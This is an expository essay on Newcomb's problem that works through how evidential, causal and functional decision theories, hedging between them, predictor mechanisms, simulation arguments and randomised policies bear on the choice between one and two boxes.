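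An agent who weights V and U can still lose money in other problems where causal theorists do. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's box sale, with a seller who is right 75 percent of the time, buying the better box has a V of −$0.25 and a U of at least $0.50. If w is the weight on V, the decision value of buying is at least $0.50 − $0.75w, so anyone whose w is less than two-thirds will buy and lose 25 cents on average.

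### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Nozick thought both principles have authority over a choice. An agent might instead think only one is correct but be unsure which. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that such an agent should hedge by giving more attention to the theory on which more is at stake. One way to hedge is to weight each theory's expected utility by the agent's credence in it. If w is the credence in evidential decision theory, the earlier algebra and the figures in the table still apply.

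The two interpretations differ over what could change w. If w is a credence, arguments can change it. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a book arrives from the year 10,000 containing a completely convincing proof of the correct decision theory, and reading it costs $5. An agent who already knew whether they would follow V or U would have no use for the book. Without the book, an agent who is evenly split between the two theories and faces a 60 percent accurate predictor would take one box. If the book showed that the causal theory was right, they would take both boxes and gain $1,000 by that theory's standard. The book is therefore worth up to $500 to them. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to pay for it when lives are at stake, and take this as a sign that some sense of "ought" depends on uncertainty about decision theory.

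They also describe two cases that neither theory alone handles well together. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000, the opaque box may hold $1 million, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate. That is exactly the evidential threshold for those prizes, so V is $990,000 for both acts, while U is $980,000 higher for two-boxing. In the second, the transparent box is empty, so U is the same for both acts, while V is $980,000 higher for one-boxing. It seems sensible to take both boxes in the first case and one in the second. An agent with some credence in each theory will do this however they divide that credence, but a pure evidentialist is indifferent in the first case and a pure causal theorist is indifferent in the second.

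Another pair of cases, from MacAskill's earlier work, is less convincing because it requires a practically perfect predictor. In the first, the agent can leave behind a stick of gum to gain evidence that the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and the gum. MacAskill and colleagues say that V favours one-boxing in both cases, but only by the value of the gum in the second, so the agent should take both boxes there. But at 99 percent accuracy, one-boxing in the second case saves 990,000 lives on average and two-boxing saves 1,010,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend two-boxing. If the gum is worth a millionth of a life, V favours one-boxing there only when the predictor errs less than once in about two trillion forecasts.

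People do seem to respond to stakes as they would if they were hedging. MacAskill and colleagues report a study they ran with others in which participants were more likely to one-box when more was at stake for the evidential theory than for the causal one.

#### Can the two theories' values be compared?

The calculation makes sense only if a unit of V and a unit of U measure the same thing. Similar comparisons are notoriously hard in ethics. For example, someone unsure whether to judge an act by its consequences or by fixed duties has no obvious way to say how many lives saved would outweigh one broken duty.

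MacAskill and colleagues think values are easier to compare across decision theories, because evidential and causal decision theory disagree only about which probabilities to use. An agent's values come from elsewhere, such as a moral theory or the agent's own preferences, so the agent can put the same values into both formulas, and a dollar or a life then counts equally in each. MacAskill and colleagues add that a mathematical result by James Joyce allows one to derive a shared scale of value from preferences and comparative beliefs, using what the two theories have in common before the agent supposes performing any particular act.

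One objection is that this choice of scale biases the result in favour of evidential decision theory. The objection draws an analogy with total utilitarianism, on which the sum of everyone's welfare matters, and average utilitarianism, on which welfare per person matters. If one sets the two theories equal in a one-person world, then giving everyone in a world of a billion people one extra unit of welfare is a billion times more important on the total view than on the average view. A person who hedged between the two theories would nearly always follow the total view, which some philosophers regard as a good reason to reject the scale.

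MacAskill and colleagues reply that their own scale doesn't always favour V. In their example, an agent chooses between boxes whose contents will go to a charity. The transparent box holds $10,000, the opaque box may hold $20,000, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate. These facts alone would give one-boxing a lead of $9,600 under V. But the agent also has an evil twin who always makes the same choice, faces the same problem with half the money, and gives it to an organisation that cancels out the charity's work. One-boxing is evidence that the twin will get more money too, so its lead under V falls to $4,800. Two-boxing still leads by $10,000 under U.

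Such examples show that the scale can favour either side, but MacAskill and colleagues expect it to favour V in most situations that an altruist will face. Suppose that n other people face the same boxes, and that each is more likely to one-box by some amount δ given that the agent does. An altruist cares about their winnings as well, so the lead of one-boxing under V becomes

(1 + nδ) × (dM − K),

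while the lead of two-boxing under U is still K, since the agent does not influence anyone else. In their medical version of the problem, the opaque box may hold ten doses of a cure and the transparent box holds one. With a 60 percent accurate predictor, V favours one-boxing by one life. An agent with only 1 percent credence in evidential decision theory would take both boxes if nobody else were involved, but would take one if there were more than 9,800 others and δ were 0.01.

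When dM is less than K, V favours two-boxing however many other people there are. At an accuracy of 0.54, for example, V favours two-boxing in the medical version, and other people's correlated choices only increase two-boxing's advantage. As the number of people grows, the accuracy at which the hedging altruist switches to one-boxing falls towards 0.55, the ordinary evidential threshold for these prizes. With a small credence in evidential decision theory, someone who wants money for themselves still has a high threshold, but the wager makes an altruist in a large enough world choose almost as an evidentialist would.

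MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people should hedge. Under an alternative they call "My Favourite Theory", an agent follows whichever theory they find most probable, so someone with 51 percent credence in causal decision theory would two-box however accurate the predictor is. To choose between that rule and hedging, the agent needs a theory of how to act when uncertain about decision theories. The agent may be uncertain about that theory too and need another to resolve the uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has a solution but don't provide one.

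### Predictors that are never wrong

Others favor one-boxing only if the predictor is perfect. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick, though a two-boxer, found the case for one-boxing compelling if the agent knows that the predictor is never wrong. According to Leslie, many people think that one-boxing is the only rational policy if the forecast is certain to be correct, but that one should take both boxes if there is the slightest chance of a mistake.

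Certainty seems to matter because it removes two of the four possible outcomes. If the forecast is sure to match the choice, the agent gets $1,000,000 for one-boxing or $1,000 for two-boxing, and cannot leave with nothing or with $1,001,000. The dominance argument compares the two choices under the same forecast, and that comparison no longer seems relevant.

It is hard to see why the right choice should change when the predictor's accuracy falls slightly below 1, because the gap between the two options barely changes under either V or U. If the predictor makes one mistake in a million, V is $999,999 for one-boxing and $1,001 for two-boxing, so one-boxing leads by only $2 less than with a perfect predictor. Under U, two-boxing leads by $1,000 in both cases.

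Arif Ahmed makes the objection in general terms in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*. He argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. This illusion is plausibly the certainty effect, the tendency to value a rise in probability from 99 to 100 percent much more than an equal rise in the middle of the scale.

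Defenders of the exception can answer that certainty differs in kind from high probability. If the forecast is certain to be correct, that fact and the agent's choice together entail what is in the box, which they don't if the forecast is only 99.9999 percent likely to be correct. But the choice can help entail the contents of the box without influencing them. A causal theorist can accept that the predictor never in fact makes a mistake and still say that a one-boxer who finds the million could have taken the thousand as well, in which case the predictor would have been wrong.

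The exception would also have little practical use. Neal doubts that any participant could be certain that a real predictor is perfect. An agent who is 99.9 percent sure that the predictor is perfect, and who thinks it is 99 percent accurate if not, has an overall p of 0.99999 and so should take both boxes on the view in question.

Schmidtz and Wright suspect that Nozick was wrong even about the perfect case, because he did not say how the predictor managed never to err. In their own example, the predictor has no million dollars and always leaves the opaque box empty. Someone explains this to each player, who therefore takes both boxes, so the forecast of two-boxing is always right. Taking both boxes is obviously correct here, so an unbroken record is not enough to justify one-boxing. But this predictor does not have a p of 1 in the sense used for the threshold, because it would have been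 wrong about anyone who took one box.

They say this is the only way they can make sense of a predictor that is never wrong while the choice has no influence on the box. Neal describes another way, though it doesn't apply to human beings. If the participant were a computer program in an artificial environment, the predictor could run an exact copy on a faster machine and read off the choice. This would make the predictor perfectly accurate about both acts, and would also raise the question of whether the participant might be the copy.

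Nozick's weighting can move the accuracy at which an agent switches to one-boxing close to perfection without a sudden reversal, but it makes the preference for one-boxing very slight. With a weight w of 0.00101 on evidential expected utility, an agent starts to one-box at an accuracy of about 0.995. Even against a perfect predictor, one-boxing leads by only $10 in decision value. People who feel strongly that one should take one box from a perfect predictor do not seem to regard the decision as that close.

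Under the continuity objection, the right choice should be the same on both sides of the line, whichever choice that is. Lewis met this requirement by two-boxing at every accuracy, and Leslie meets it by one-boxing on both sides. Leslie imagines a predictor that runs a computer replica of the player and is right 92 percent of the time. In his view, only the error rate matters to the rational choice, not whether the 8 percent of errors come from random voltage irregularities in an excellent replica or from the crudeness of a poor one.

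### What the predictor knows

An agent may also learn little from a predictor's high success rate if the predictor knows nothing that the agent does not. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, analyses a predictor that shares the player's prior beliefs and has all the player's information and more. This predictor calculates a probability, ω, that the player will one-box, then puts the million in the box with probability ω.

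The player does not know ω but has expectations about it. Let m be the player's own probability of one-boxing. Because the predictor has better information and the same starting beliefs, the player should expect ω to be m on average, and should expect to one-box with probability ω given that the predictor has reached that figure. It follows that the probability of a full box is E[ω²]/m given one-boxing and (m − E[ω²])/(1 − m) given two-boxing, where E stands for the player's expectation. Subtracting one from the other gives

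d = Var(ω) / (m(1 − m)).

The variance of ω measures how far the player expects the predictor's extra information to move its opinion. If the player is evenly split and thinks the predictor will settle on either 40 or 60 percent, the variance is 0.01 and d is 0.04. One-boxing is then better by $39,000 under V. If the predictor has no extra information, ω is certain to equal m, so d is zero and two-boxing is better.

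A predictor can have an impressive record even when the player's choice is no evidence about its prediction. Suppose a player is 99 percent sure of one-boxing, and the predictor flips a coin weighted to fill the box 99 percent of the time. The coin's result will match the player's choice about 98 percent of the time, though neither is evidence about the other. Hoang compares the acts by their conditional expected rewards, so the threshold for one-boxing is still the evidential one. If the player is equally likely to choose either act and the prizes are the usual ones, the predictor's extra information must typically move its opinion by more than about 1.6 percentage points for one-boxing to be the better choice.

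### Predictors that run the agent's own decision procedure

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in their 2017 paper of that name, makes the choice depend on how the predictor works. On this view, an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, just as a calculator's display is the output of addition. Other things may compute the same function, including a predictor that simulates the agent. The agent should therefore choose the output that would have the best results, counting every place where that output has an effect. This includes a simulation that ran yesterday, even though today's choice cannot cause anything that happened then.

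Suppose that a predictor runs the agent's decision procedure with probability s, copies the result exactly, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

If the procedure's output is to one-box, the box is full with that probability. If the output is to two-box, the box is full with probability (1 − s)/2. Writing F for the expected utility that functional decision theory assigns,

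F(one-boxing) − F(two-boxing) = sM − K.

Under functional decision theory, one-boxing has the higher expected utility when s is greater than r, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. The predictor's accuracy at that threshold is 0.5005. Evidential decision theory has the same threshold, so the two theories agree about this kind of predictor.

They disagree about a predictor that is equally accurate but relies on a trait unrelated to the agent's decision procedure, such as birthplace. The procedure's output doesn't affect where the agent was born, so s is zero and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If a predictor combines the two methods, functional decision theory counts only the part of d that comes from running the procedure. All the predictors in the following table are 60 percent accurate.

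| Source of the predictor's accuracy | Lead under V | Lead under functional decision theory | Lead under U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the procedure 20% of the time | $199,000 | $199,000 | −$1,000 |
| Runs the procedure 10% of the time and uses a trait for the rest of its success | $199,000 | $99,000 | −$1,000 |
| Uses an unrelated trait | $199,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

An agent who doesn't know the mechanism can average s over the possibilities, just as an evidentialist averages d. With the usual prizes, functional decision theory recommends the same choice as V if there is even a 1 percent chance that the predictor works as in the first row.

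MacAskill criticised this reliance on mechanism in a 2019 essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. One could take a physical process that merely happens to be correlated with people's choices and gradually make it more complicated and more like an agent making forecasts. At some stage, functional decision theory's recommendation would change from two-boxing to one-boxing. MacAskill found it implausible that a tiny change in the process's physical make-up could affect what the agent ought to do, especially if the process's accuracy stayed the same.

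Sjölander's examples of evidence that would fall in the disputed area are a person's eye movements, body language and neural activity. The way the person makes decisions could affect all three. A predictor that uses such evidence does more than read a birth certificate, but it does not obviously run the person's decision procedure.

One reply is that the value of one-boxing can change gradually even though the recommendation switches abruptly. If a process can resemble the agent's procedure to a greater or lesser degree, s can rise smoothly, and one-boxing's advantage, sM − K, rises with it from −$1,000. The recommendation switches where the two acts are equally good, as it does at the evidential threshold. This reply works well if s is the probability that the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure. It is less clear what s should be if the predictor certainly runs a similar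 but not identical procedure, and functional decision theory has no agreed way to measure that similarity. MacAskill also doubted that there is always an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process is running.

Defenders can add that small physical facts matter in causal decision theory too. Suppose that a machine would put the million in the box as soon as the agent declined the thousand, but a wire has come loose. Causal expected utility, U, favours two-boxing while the wire is loose and one-boxing once someone reconnects it. Nobody counts it against the theory that a short piece of wire makes this difference. A causal theorist will answer that the wire determines whether the act has an effect, whereas the agent cannot influence a past simulation, however closely it resembles the agent. But the theorist is then assuming that only causal influence matters, which is the point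 in dispute.

### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal agrees that the mechanism matters, but he starts from causal decision theory. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor of human choices would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how something functions, as many philosophers of mind believe, the simulated person will be conscious too. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes then cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation.

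The choice has a different effect in each case. For the real participant, one-boxing loses the thousand. For the simulated one, it causes the predictor to put the million in the real opaque box. Assume that the simulated participant wants the real one to be rich, and that the agent thinks it equally likely that they are either. Then

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = ½ × M − ½ × K = $499,500.

One-boxing's lead over two-boxing under U does not depend on how reliably the simulated and real participants make the same choice. Under V, the lead is $999,000 multiplied by that accuracy. The two leads are equal at an accuracy of one half, where neither participant's choice is evidence of the other's, and V's is larger at higher accuracies. Both theories recommend one-boxing at all of these accuracies.

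Neal's margin is constant because he assumes that all errors come from the two participants choosing differently. He mentions that errors could also arise from a careless assistant sometimes putting the wrong contents in the box. U would then depend on accuracy too. If the simulation was perfect but the assistant's mistakes reduced the accuracy to 60 percent, the simulated participant's choice would change the probability of a full box by only 20 percentage points. One-boxing would lead by ½ × $200,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $99,500, and its lead would disappear at an accuracy of 50.05 percent.

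One-boxing can have the higher U even if the agent thinks they are probably not the simulation. If they give probability z to being the simulation, and the simulated choice settles what goes in the box, one-boxing has the higher U when zM exceeds (1 − z)K. With the usual prizes, z must be above 1 in 1,001. If the predictor simulates only a share s of participants and tosses a coin for the others, every 1,000 sessions would include 1,000 real participants and 1,000 × s simulated ones. An agent who considers themselves equally likely to be any of these has odds of s to 1 of being a simulation, and should one-box when s is greater than r. Functional decision theory gives the same condition. If the agent instead assigns probability s to a simulation having been run, and then an even chance to being it, s must be above about 0.002.

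Causal theorists may reject the assumption that the simulated participant cares about the real one. Without that concern, the simulated participant would have no reason to leave the real one the million, and Neal agrees that U would then favour two-boxing. He thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who shares all the real participant's thoughts and might be that person. The theory of consciousness may also be wrong. If the simulation had no experiences, any conscious participant could infer that they were the real one, and Neal thinks the causal argument for two-boxing would then apply. But at these stakes, U favours one-boxing even if the agent has very little confidence in the theory. With a 1 percent credence in it, the probability of being the simulation would be 0.5 percent, and U would still be about $4,000 higher for one-boxing.

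On this account, accuracy matters because it is evidence of how the predictor works. Neal thinks participants should take both boxes if the predictor uses a few ordinary categories, which will make it only moderately accurate, and one box if it is so accurate that it must be using simulation. This comes close to Nozick's pattern without giving any weight to V. It also lets Neal explain why one-boxing seems attractive at very high accuracy without conceding that correlation alone is a reason to act.

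### Randomised policies

Some predictors make it best to leave the choice partly to chance. Neal considers one that runs three simulations of the participant and forecasts whatever the majority choose. Suppose that the real and simulated participants each one-box with probability x, independently of one another. The majority will one-box with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, so the real participant's average winnings are

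M × [3x² − 2x³] + K × (1 − x).

With the usual prizes, the best probability x of taking one box is about 0.99983. Someone who two-boxes with the small remaining probability sometimes wins the extra thousand, and if only one of the three simulations two-boxes, the majority still predicts one-boxing. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents. Neal uses the example to show that randomising can help at all, which counts against the idea that a person and their simulations should think of themselves as a single agent making a single choice.

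The same probability is also best from the participant's own point of view. Each participant has a three-quarters chance of being a simulation, but a simulated choice affects the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree. When x is 0.99983, the real participant's expected gain from a simulated one-box choice equals the expected loss of the thousand. The participant therefore has no reason, under either V or U, to regret whichever choice the random process selects.

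Sjölander gives a more general condition for a policy-maker who can impose a single way of choosing on a whole population. Let y be the probability that people two-box under the policy, and Q(y) the resulting probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Average winnings are

yK + (1 − Q(y))M.

A small increase in y adds K times that increase from the transparent box and costs M times the resulting increase in Q. Everyone should two-box if the slope of Q is always less than r, and one-box if it is always greater. A randomised policy can do best only where the slope of Q equals r.

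That condition is not sufficient, because a point where the slope equals r can be the worst policy nearby. It is a local maximum of average winnings if the slope is increasing there. For Neal's three simulations, the slope of Q is 6y(1 − y), which equals 0.001 at two points. The slope is increasing at the first, where y is about 0.00017, and this is Neal's best policy. It is decreasing at the second, where y is about 0.99983 and average winnings are about eight cents below the $1,000 from always two-boxing.

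Randomising can help more if the predictor responds to it less smoothly. Suppose the predictor can read the probability a person has settled on, and forecasts one-boxing whenever that probability is at least one half. A person who tosses a fair coin will always find the million and collect the extra thousand half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. The predictor's forecast will match only half of such people's choices. Nozick's original version rules this out, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal sees no good reason for that restriction.

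A person who adopts the coin-toss policy may still have trouble keeping to it. They know that the predictor has read their policy and filled the opaque box, so their final choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. If the coin lands on one-boxing, ignoring it and taking the thousand as well would have a higher V and a higher U. But a predictor that could foresee this would have left the opaque box empty.
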